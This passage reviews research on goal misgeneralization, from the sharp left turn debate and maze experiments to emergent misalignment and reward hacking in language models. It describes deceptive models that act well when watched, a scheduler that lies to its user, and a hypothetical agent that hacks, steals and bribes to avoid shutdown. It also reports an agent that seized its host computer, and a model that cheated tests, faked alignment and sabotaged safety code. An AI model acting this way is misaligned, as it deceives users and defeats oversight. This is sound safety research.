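The contrast between goals and beliefs is less stark than it first looks. The wrong goal in CoinRun did produce corrective feedback whenever the coin was somewhere else, because agents that ran for the end missed the reward. Training also corrects skills only in the situations it includes, so a robot that has never met a ramp has not been corrected for driving badly on one. The forecast therefore depends on Soares's claim about the attractor, that competence has a common core which carries success in familiar cases over to unfamiliar ones, and that goals have no such core. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the related argument that neural network training's inductive bias toward simple solutions helps "acting smart" to generalize more than it helps "acting aligned with human values".

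One commenter on Soares's post granted that accurate thinking and coherent goal pursuit might share a deep structure, but doubted that AI systems would develop both at the same time. The commenter imagined someone before the industrial revolution who knew that matter and energy are equivalent, and who concluded that machines releasing enormous energy would soon create enormous amounts of matter. That conclusion is false because even enormous amounts of energy are equivalent to very little matter. The commenter argued that AI systems might likewise become superhuman scientists well before they pursue goals coherently enough to resist shutdown.

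Soares names a few things that would change his mind, such as a technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he can't say exactly which thresholds. He also concedes that, inconveniently, people who doubt his view now are liable to go on doubting it until it is too late, because he thinks most of the early evidence is already in. This leaves outsiders with few ways to check his view.

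#### The evolution analogy

Both men argue from human evolution, which Hubinger and colleagues had used mainly to explain their concepts. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and this served their inclusive genetic fitness, or success at spreading their genes, well enough. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented contraception and went on enjoying food. Humans became capable of reaching the Moon, but the connection between their desires and genetic fitness broke. Yudkowsky calls human evolution the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced general intelligence.

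Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the analogy fails for both capabilities and goals. On capabilities, he notes that genes change slightly once a generation, while each brain learns throughout its life and loses what it has learned at death. At two updates a second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of evolution. Pope calculates that once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than through biological evolution. In his account, humans advanced so quickly because nearly all of this learning had previously been lost. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, so they have no comparable loss to recover.

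Pope's objection about goals bears more directly on goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent is one trained network that plays two kinds of level. But a person in the ancestral environment and a person today have different brains, and each brain learns from its own rewards from birth. Pope says they are separate training runs on different data, so the difference between them is not an example of a trained system behaving differently when its surroundings change.

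Pope seems right on this point, but this weakens the case for goal misgeneralization less than it might appear to. The game experiments show the failure without relying on the analogy to evolution. However, they don't show that we should expect the failure as systems become generally capable, which is what Soares and Yudkowsky wanted the analogy to support.

Pope accepts that AI could advance suddenly, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather their own training data. He expects alignment methods mostly to survive such jumps. In support, he lists eight methods, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent technical advances, such as better use of computing power and memory, and says he doesn't expect any of the advances to wreck any of the methods. That is some evidence that the methods aren't fragile, but most of the advances make training cheaper or more efficient.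 Soares is worried about systems that acquire options they never had in training, and storing a network's numbers more efficiently doesn't provide those options.

#### Replies to Pope, and the opposite forecast

Pope also holds that once people understand why human capabilities jumped, and see that the cause is absent from AI development, they should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this "quite a leap" and argues that the same standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since the mechanism is seldom identical. A rejoinder in the same source holds that the causes are too different even if one compares evolution to the programmers instead of to the training algorithm, because programmers choose a method for reasons that have nothing in common with whatever made evolution "choose" one.

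A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees that evolution is not a great analogy for AI development but disputes Pope's account of human progress. It argues that people don't just pass on ideas, but also select the ones that hold together and build new ones from them. For example, mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data. An AI system with all of these abilities could go far beyond existing human knowledge. The review judged that the public models of its time did not have them to any significant degree, mainly because they didn't retain what they had worked out, but it did not rule out that models would have them within a year.

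On this account, the contraceptives and video games matter because humans made them. People created their own distribution shift by making discoveries that gave them new choices. The methods behind those discoveries kept working because they work in any orderly world. A system that does research for months might also create its own distribution shift, and meet situations that its designers could not have included in its training because nobody had thought of them.

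Beren Millidge made the opposite forecast in a 2024 essay, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. The basic argument is that judging an outcome is often easier than bringing it about. Someone who has never driven a forklift can still see whether the parcels have arrived. Likewise, a language model trained on a lot of text about what people value might recognize a bad result in an unfamiliar situation long before it could produce a good one.

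This is plausible as a claim about knowledge, but Soares had already said that he would not count it as evidence about goals. He writes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that nobody should infer that cleverer chimpanzees would be more willing than cleverer squirrels to give up hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. The disagreement is about whether a system's knowledge of what people want will guide its behavior. Training could connect the two, but in goal misgeneralization it connects behavior to something else.

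The review attributes part of the dispute to different assumptions about supervision. If people check each new kind of task a system takes on, they have a chance to correct a wrong goal when it first appears. If the system works on its own for long periods, it keeps getting feedback from the world on its skills but none from people on its goal. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

Another question is how well a goal has to generalize. Carlsmith's late-2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticizes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay is part of a series describing a path to building powerful AI safely, in which people have enough control over AI systems' motivations and options to make use of the systems' labor. If that is the standard, a goal that would go wrong in some possible situations need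 not be fatal, as long as the system doesn't encounter them.

These arguments concern systems more capable than any in the experiments. Testing the arguments would require training a series of increasingly capable systems, putting each through the same distribution shift, and measuring separately how much of its skill and how much of the intended goal it retained.

### Three scenarios and what they assume

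Shah and colleagues describe three hypothetical ways in which goal misgeneralization could do serious harm. Each needs something in addition to a wrong goal.

#### Two models that look the same

In the most abstract scenario, training could produce either of two very knowledgeable systems. One does its task as intended. The other pursues some undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, so it behaves exactly like the first during training. Correct feedback therefore can't favor either system.

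The goal of the robot at dock 4 matched the reward only by coincidence, and only while the parcels stayed put. The deceptive model doesn't need such a coincidence, because good behavior serves almost any long-term goal for the time being. A much wider range of goals could therefore fit its training. Moving the coins wouldn't expose it either, since it would still collect them.

A deceptive model would need *situational awareness*, which Ngo and colleagues describe as the skill of using knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. It would have to know that it is a machine learning system, what its supervisors are looking for, and how they treat systems that fall short. Ngo and colleagues report that an early version of GPT-4 answered 85 percent of a set of difficult questions about topics such as its architecture and training, but they distinguish answering such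 questions from using the knowledge unprompted. The model would also need a goal that extends beyond its training, because it would gain nothing by waiting if its goal concerned only the current run. Finally, it would have to hide that goal consistently enough to pass every check.

A system doesn't need much understanding to behave differently under observation. Ngo and colleagues mention simulated organisms that evolved to recognize when an experimenter was evaluating them. The organisms stopped an unwanted behavior during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards, presumably without understanding anything.

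#### The scheduler from before the pandemic

The next system learns to arrange Alice's social life before COVID-19. She always meets her friends in restaurants, so it learns to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever she prefers. During the pandemic she asks for a video call. The system reminds her how much she has missed the curry at her usual place, and when she says she doesn't want to get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

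This scheduler needs a goal strong enough to override a direct request and the skill to persuade, but it doesn't need a plan that outlasts the conversation or any idea that it is an AI system. A scheduler with only a habit of suggesting restaurants would offer a table and then book the call when Alice declined. If she had sometimes turned down a suggestion during training, the correct feedback would probably have taught the system to accept her refusal.

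Shah and colleagues use the story to make a broader point about conditions that never change during training, such as the absence of a major war or the availability of cheap clean water. If one of these conditions changed in a world with many powerful AI systems, a few systems could fail, which would push the world further from what the others had trained on and cause more failures. The systems would have to depend on one another for this to happen, but they wouldn't need to have wrong goals, since systems that simply broke down could set off the cascade just as well.

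#### The programmer that wants its work merged

In the longest scenario, a company trains a system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a person must accept by clicking "merge". The company trains it on human programmers' comparisons of pairs of proposals, much as OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The system becomes extremely good at writing pull requests, but its goal is to get people to click "merge", which so far has meant writing useful code.

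The system has internet access and learns about its own situation from what it reads, including that its overseers would shut it down if it did something catastrophic. When it is confident that nobody will notice, it breaks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars, bribes people to merge whatever it submits, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it.

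Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules such a catastrophe out. The story requires more than either of the other two: situational awareness, superhuman skill at hacking, and a goal that covers all future clicks, not just the one on the current proposal. A system that wanted only its current pull request accepted would have little reason to steal billions.

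The story also assumes that human reviewers always gave correct feedback, which is hard to do. If they sometimes preferred code that looked good over code that was good, their comparisons would have rewarded the system for winning approval rather than for writing good code, and its goal would have come at least partly from a flaw in its reward.

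## Predicting and correcting the goals that agents learn (2022 to 2026)

A wrong goal would be less worrying if designers could predict it from an agent's training or correct it before it caused harm. Researchers have tried both since 2022, mostly with agents in small mazes and simple games, where they can change one thing at a time.

### Why an agent learns the proxy

Langosco and colleagues suggested two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not later.

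Both conditions are necessary. Without variety, the agent would suffer a capability failure instead. A proxy is needed because the agent earned a high reward in training, so whatever it pursued there must have gone along with the reward. If the two still went together after the shift, the agent would still do well.

They are not sufficient, because the same training with the same available proxies could produce either the warehouse robot that drives to dock 4 or the one that fetches parcels from dock 9. Inductive bias mostly determines which one the designers get.

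Agents can learn to pursue a proxy even when it sometimes fails in training. Moving 2 percent of the coins during training corrected most CoinRun agents, but Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that their maze agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues also cite Singh and others (2010), who noted that a learner with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward when trained on a proxy reward. If this holds generally, the tendency to learn proxies is part of what makes learning practical, and removing it might make an agent less skillful.

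### Predicting a goal from the training history

Because inductive bias matters so much, measuring it might make it possible to predict what an agent will pursue. Brown and Young tried this in May 2026.

Brown and Young trained agents to move through random eight-by-eight mazes toward an object with a fixed color and shape. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on a single target. Another 96 trained on one target and then on a second, with 3 million steps per target. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects and counted which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair. Some of these objects had a color or shape that no training target had.

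The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent, even though nothing in training determines how an agent should choose between them. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

Some features had much more influence than others. The cross had the most influence, and black, also the color of the maze walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things to diamonds.

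Agents trained on one target and then another also kept valuing the features of the first, even when the second stage gave no reward for them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the second target's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

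#### A small model of training

Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, imitates training with ten adjustable numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million. It gives each object a value

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's color and shape, $w$ contains the ten numbers, and $S$ is a fixed matrix that records how strongly each feature affects learning and how far training on one feature spills over to others. Leaving aside runs that reach neither object, the probability that an agent chooses object $a$ over object $b$ is

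$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_a - v_b)}}$$

Simulated training on a target with features $\phi_g$ changes $w$ until the target's value reaches $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant that reflects how reliably agents pursue their targets. If $w$ starts at zero, another object with features $\phi'$ ends up with the value

$$v' = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top} \phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^{\top} \phi_g}$$

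The second fraction measures how similar the object is to the target, given what this kind of network tends to learn. The figures below come from putting Brown and Young's fitted values into these formulas. They illustrate the method and are not results from the mazes.

| Target in training | Objects in the test | Their values | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross, red plus | 0.90, 0.42 | Blue cross, 62 percent of the time |
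| Red diamond | Blue diamond, red plus | 0.60, 1.04 | Red plus, 61 percent of the time |

So the model predicts that one agent will follow its target's shape and the other its target's color, even though both trained the same way and had red targets. Without measuring these similarities, a designer would have had no reason to expect a difference.

#### How good the predictions were

Brown and Young extended their data to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. They measured prediction error as the KL divergence from what the agents did, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The table gives the errors for training histories they left out when fitting the model.

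| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 |
| Model that ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 |
| Model that considers only the last stage | 0.207 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |

No method that adds up the values of an object's features could have got below about 0.125, even if fitted to each agent separately, so the full model came fairly close to the limit for its type. The model picked the object that the agent preferred in 79 percent of pairs, excluding near ties and runs that reached neither object. That figure may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because it comes from the data used to fit the model.

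The table also shows that an agent's whole history matters much more than the order of its stages, which had a real effect but explained little of the variation. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one target and used it to predict those with two, its error rose to 0.185, still about half the error of guessing.

The study used one kind of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent from a single random starting point. Shah and colleagues had noted that the starting point can affect which goal emerges, and the study can't separate this effect from other influences on any one agent's goal.

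The method is also limited in practice because Brown and Young had to watch many agents in test mazes before they could fill in the matrix $S$. It predicts how new training histories affect features that someone has already measured. The target could be anywhere in these mazes, so the matrix has no entry for location and can't help predict whether the warehouse robot will learn to find parcels or to find dock 4.

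### Looking for the goal inside the policy

Alexander Turner, who had argued that reward only strengthens the computations that lead to it, helped look for a goal inside a trained network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese near the top right corner. A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes from a particular image, and the team found eleven channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by changing these activations while the network was running, without training it further.

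Changing an activation is a better test of what drives an agent's behavior than finding one that responds to cheese. A CoinRun network had features that responded to coins, but its agent ran past the coins.

The control was only partial, and the network pursued different goals in different mazes, so the eleven channels were not the whole explanation. A repair of this kind can also be too narrow. Suppose an engineer found the activations that represent dock 4 in the warehouse robot and replaced them with the coordinates of dock 9. If the robot then drove smoothly to dock 9, the engineer would know that its skill was intact and its goal had been wrong. But it would still be driving to a fixed dock, and the same thing would happen when the parcels moved again. (Brown and Young cite the maze study as a way of learning what an agent values without relying on its behavior, and describe their own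 work as extending this to how training produces the values.)

#### Policies written as decision trees

Another approach is to train a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Researchers often train a neural network and then approximate it with a tree, but the tree may behave differently from the network. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoid this by training the tree itself with PPO, the algorithm used for the CoinRun agents. Only the critic is a neural network, and it takes no part in choosing actions after training.

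Marton and colleagues tested their method, SYMPOL, on a small grid world in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The policy solved it consistently. Its decision tree had rules for keeping an empty square on the agent's left, in effect following the wall, and for avoiding lava, but none for heading toward the goal. They therefore predicted that the policy would fail in other layouts, and when they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then retrained it with both in random places. The new policy solved the altered versions, and its tree included rules for recognizing the goal and walking into it.

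Marton and colleagues call the original fault goal misgeneralization, but it looks more like a capability failure, since the agent had trained on a single layout and got stuck in others. This is only a minor objection to the method, because the fault was visible in the tree before anyone ran a test.

Readability can greatly reduce performance. After pruning, the trees had about 50 nodes on average. They matched an ordinary network at balancing a pole on a cart (both scored 500) and beat it in one of the lava worlds (0.95 against 0.76), but they did much worse in a game about landing a spacecraft (−57 against 241).

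The trees were also easy to read partly because the grid world labels its squares, so a tree could test directly whether there was lava ahead. A robot's camera produces only pixels, and an engineer would learn very little from a tree that tested the brightness of individual pixels. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, which includes the same case study, Marton (2026) acknowledges that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text.

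### Training on the situations that matter

Marton and colleagues used the trees to find the fault but repaired it with *domain randomization*, which means training on situations drawn at random from a wide range. This is the most obvious remedy, and it had already worked in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld. The 2022 experiments left unclear how much variation is needed.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested minimax regret as a way to mitigate goal misgeneralization in three grid games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of *distinguishing* levels, in which the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behavior, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

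In the dish game, domain randomization produced the intended goal once about 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing, while the other two games needed about 10 percent. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and a designer can include some distinguishing levels and still train an agent that learns the wrong goal.

#### Why rare examples may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever distinguishing levels are too rare. Suppose the best possible score is 1, and training stops at a policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ of training, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere.

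Suppose the parcels are at dock 9 in one training run out of 1,000, and the designers stop training when the robot is within 0.01 of the best average. A robot that always drives to dock 4 falls 0.001 short of that average, so the designers accept it. Once the parcels move to dock 9 permanently, it delivers nothing. The theorem shows only that training may produce this robot, because it doesn't account for inductive bias.

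Their remedy is to judge a policy by its worst situations instead of its average. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an opponent chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$ that makes it largest:

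$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi; \Lambda)$$

Against the robot that always drives to dock 4, the opponent would put the parcels at dock 9 in every run, which gives a regret of 1. A robot that fetches parcels from anywhere has no regret in any level, so the smallest achievable regret is 0. Any policy within 0.01 of this minimum can lose at most 0.01 under the worst mix of levels, and therefore under whatever mix it meets after training. This is the second theorem, which assumes the agent can tell which level it is in. A slightly weaker version holds when it can't.

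#### How the method worked in practice

No one can search all mixes of levels, so existing methods approximate the opponent with a program. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two of these methods. The simpler one stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to these levels and keeps the changed levels that raise the regret further.

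In the corner game, domain randomization needed about 10 percent of levels to be distinguishing, while every version of the new method succeeded with 1 percent. The best version, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible score, succeeded in all three games even when 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing.

Designers usually can't calculate the best possible score. The alternative was to estimate it from the highest score the agent had ever reached in a level. In Keys and Chests, an agent seldom scores well by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the program passed over the levels that would have exposed the agent's tendency to pursue keys. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

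The program also has to be able to reach a distinguishing level. When there were none in training, it could find one only if its random changes could separate the cheese from the corner. With such changes, ACCEL still prevented the failure. The reward in the level it finds must also be correct, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that this may not be true of unusual cases the designers never thought about.

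They expect minimax regret to work better as AI systems improve, because a more capable opponent should be better at finding situations that reveal a wrong goal. This would partly answer Ngo and colleagues' worry that greater capability makes a wrong goal worse, at least for goals that can be exposed in a simulator.

### Asking which goal the designers meant

If no training level separates the proxy from the goal, the information needed to tell them apart must come from another source. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) got it from a person's answer to a single question.

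An agent first trained on levels with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, where it received no reward. An algorithm called ACE compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two hypotheses, that the reward was for reaching the far right or that it was for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with displaced coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

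Armstrong and colleagues tested their agents on 50,000 new levels with displaced coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5 percent |
| Ordinary training | 59.1 percent |
| Trained on the average of both hypotheses | 65.4 percent |
| Trained on the hypothesis a person chose | 71.7 percent |

They describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement, measured by the margin over random moves (16.2 percentage points against 3.6). The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the scores don't show how often it missed for lack of skill. One example gives better evidence that its goal had changed. The ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the new agent turned back for the coin behind it.

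ACE is proprietary, and the paper explains little about how ACE forms its hypotheses, so other researchers would have trouble checking the result. Armstrong and colleagues also trained the agent in the new levels in advance. They withheld the reward from those levels, but the agent had already seen what would change.

#### A language model as the judge

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to judge an agent's behavior. They trained a maze agent for two thirds of its 75 million training steps with the cheese in or near the top right corner. GPT-4 then read descriptions of 300 of the agent's runs and suggested how its goal might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80 percent of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.

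Nait El Barj and Sautory next ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and asked GPT-4 to pick the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They asked about each pair twice, once in each order, because GPT-4 tended to favor whichever run came second. They then trained a reward model on these answers and used it in place of the original reward for the rest of the agent's training, which took place in the original mazes.

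The agent did better than an ordinary agent in random mazes for seven of the ten region sizes tested, and about as well for the other three. It gained the most when the region had size 4 and nothing when the cheese was always in the same place. GPT-4's preferences may have been correct, but in those training mazes, rewards for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner still led to the same behavior.

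GPT-4 could solve only 10 percent of the mazes itself, yet it judged correctly in 77 percent of cases whether a given path reached the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as promising for supervising systems that are better at a task than their supervisor. But half of the paths did reach the cheese, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Much more capable language models have appeared since and would probably make fewer mistakes as judges. Better judgment would not solve the problem with the fixed cheese, though, because that problem came from the mazes.

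### Knowing what will change

In the example Nait El Barj and Sautory give, GPT-4 listed eight possible problems. The cheese's location came second, after moving walls and before larger mazes. The list also included irregular shapes, new starting points and fake cheeses. Nait El Barj and Sautory acted only on the location, which they knew was the right choice because they had set up the problem.

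A designer with a real system doesn't have this advantage. A complete list of the features that might change would solve most of the problem, because the designer could vary each one independently in training and no proxy on the list would stay correlated with the reward. Twenty features would need only twenty kinds of variation. The danger comes from a feature that nobody listed, such as a lamp that has always hung over the parcels.

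These remedies reduce the difficulty but do not remove it. Engineers can use a readable tree to see which features the policy uses, if someone has named those features. Minimax regret finds the revealing levels automatically, but only among those its simulator can produce. Armstrong and colleagues' agent formed its own hypotheses after it had seen the coin in new places, so the same method would not work for a warehouse robot until somebody moved the parcels.

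An agent could instead wait until it meets an unfamiliar situation and then ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite 2024 work by Trinh and others in which an agent detects such situations and can ask an expert for the best action, but incurs a penalty for asking. They suggest designers may need something like this when no level available before deployment distinguishes the proxy from the goal.

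The trouble with asking is that an agent may do it far too often. Suppose that twenty features of the warehouse never changed in training, so the robot keeps one hypothesis about its goal for each. If each feature changes on 5 percent of days, independently of the others, the chance that at least one has changed on a given day is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A robot that stops whenever its hypotheses disagree would call for help on almost two days out of three, although the only feature that matters, the location of the parcels, changes on one day in twenty. Someone who has to answer all these calls may start to do so carelessly, or switch the safeguard off.

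The robot should ask less often as the answers rule out hypotheses. Once someone has told it that the lamp doesn't matter, it doesn't need to ask about the lamp again. An agent could avoid asking by acting on a compromise between the hypotheses, but Armstrong and colleagues' agent got the coin 6 percentage points less often when it did this than when a person chose for it. The task also favored compromise, because an agent can often pick up a coin on its way to the right.

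How often a system should ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The warehouse robot could go to dock 4 without asking, find it empty and try the next dock. A system that controls a power grid might have to ask even if nineteen out of twenty questions turn out to be unnecessary.

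## The distinction applied to language models and agents (2023 to 2026)

The researchers who trained the maze agents wrote the reward, generated every training level and chose what would change in the test. A company that trains a large language model knows much less about what its training rewards, what the training data contains and how a new situation differs from it. The company can usually tell whether a misbehaving model acted competently. It is harder to tell whether the training feedback was correct and whether the situation was new, and a failure is goal misgeneralization only if both are true.

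### Several kinds of training, and a prompt

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then train it on sample answers and human judgments, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, and on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Each stage has its own feedback, so the model has no single base objective against which to compare its behavior. For example, an invented reference to a scientific article may be quite a good guess at how a scholarly text might continue, but it is useless to someone who wants to read the article.

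The prompt supplies another part of the goal. Users can ask the same model for a poem or a bug fix, and they want it to do what they ask within limits that they mostly leave unstated. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes an agent (here, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task) that was instructed to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice copy of a social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent met the requirement by taking control of the computer it was running on and changing the time there. Nobody would have approved this method, but the agent received a positive reward.

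Nobody intended to reward this behavior. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution. It learned how often such things had happened only by reviewing millions of runs. In 2022, the feedback used to train InstructGPT came from about 40 people, and even then it was unclear whether they would have preferred a refusal to a harmful answer.

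It is equally hard to tell whether a situation is new to a model. The warehouse robot's designers know that the parcels never left dock 4, but nobody can be as sure that a model's training on much of the internet, and then on millions of tasks, included nothing like the situation in which it failed.

### How two safety reports use the idea

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Two of the plan's risk areas resemble the two failures. In *misalignment*, a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, it causes harm without knowing that it will. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it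 doesn't know the line needs maintenance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses nearly the same example.

The plan separates these areas by what the system knows rather than how competently it acts, and the two criteria can classify the same case differently. The robot that drives to dock 4 acts competently but does not know that its designers wanted parcels, so on a narrow reading of "knowingly" it has made a mistake. A footnote adopts a much wider reading, which counts a system as acting knowingly even if it has only learned an "instinctive" bias, or if training has led it to honestly believe that a harmful action is good. Goal misgeneralization counts as misalignment only under this wider reading.

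Mistakes and misalignment call for different remedies. The plan lists improving a system's capabilities as one remedy for mistakes, but leaves mistakes out of its scope because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already works well when there is no adversary. To address misalignment in training, it proposes getting good oversight, using it to improve the model, and working out which tasks need oversight for the model to behave well everywhere. Better oversight would correct flawed feedback. Choosing the right tasks to oversee addresses goal misgeneralization, much as moving some of the coins did in CoinRun.

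The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts for governments, defines goal misgeneralization in its glossary as a situation in which a system correctly follows an objective in training but applies it in unintended ways in a different environment. This is looser than the research definitions and slightly misleading. It suggests that the system learned the right objective and then misapplied it, which could also describe a loss of skill, whereas the robot at dock 4 never followed the delivery objective.

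Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition, report that safety tests before release have become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Loopholes are a scoring flaw, but a model's ability to recognize a test is a bigger problem for anyone looking for a misgeneralized goal. Moving the coin, for example, reveals little about an agent's goal if the agent can tell that the move is a test. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a misgeneralized goal can stay hidden through both training and safety testing.

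### Insecure code and broader misbehavior

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests in which the assistant answered with code that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended dangerous actions, and others declared that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

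One control experiment changed only the requests, so that the user asked for the same kind of flawed code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the prompt included a certain trigger, and the trained model misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

A general loss of competence doesn't explain these results well, and later work makes that explanation even less likely. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers were misaligned, but 99 percent were coherent, compared with 67 percent coherence for an earlier model trained on insecure code. The effect also appeared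 in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found activity inside affected models that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and they restored normal behavior by training on a few hundred good examples.

Whether the feedback was correct depends on the aim. If the aim was a helpful assistant, the feedback was plainly wrong, because every example encouraged the model to give users flawed code without warning. This rules out goal misgeneralization under the definition Shah and colleagues published in 2022. If the aim was a model that writes insecure code but otherwise stays the same, the feedback was correct but incomplete, and the model generalized in a way nobody had asked for. But few people would want such a model, so this second aim is rather artificial.

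In the security-class experiment, the assistant's code was equally insecure in both versions, so the model learned to produce similar outputs, yet it generalized differently. "Harm the user" and "write whatever comes next in this exercise" both fit the secretly flawed examples, while "do what the user asks" also fits the ones for the class. Like the parcels at dock 4, the examples did not determine the broader goal. The mechanism therefore looks very much like goal misgeneralization, even though the case does not meet the condition about feedback.

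### Cheating that spreads

The models in those experiments learned from deliberately bad examples. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which starts from a more ordinary fault, training tasks that a model can cheat on. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. One trick was to make a test program exit early with a success signal even though the code didn't work.

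The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to do worse things that the training had never rewarded. When the team asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

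The cheating is specification gaming, because the tests wrongly gave full marks to code that didn't work. But the flawed reward doesn't fully explain the sabotage, since no test gave marks for that. The model seems to have generalized from cheating to broader misconduct.

In the most revealing experiment, the team left the flawed reward in place but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. Rewarding the same tricks therefore produced very different models, depending on whether the team had told the model that cheating was acceptable.

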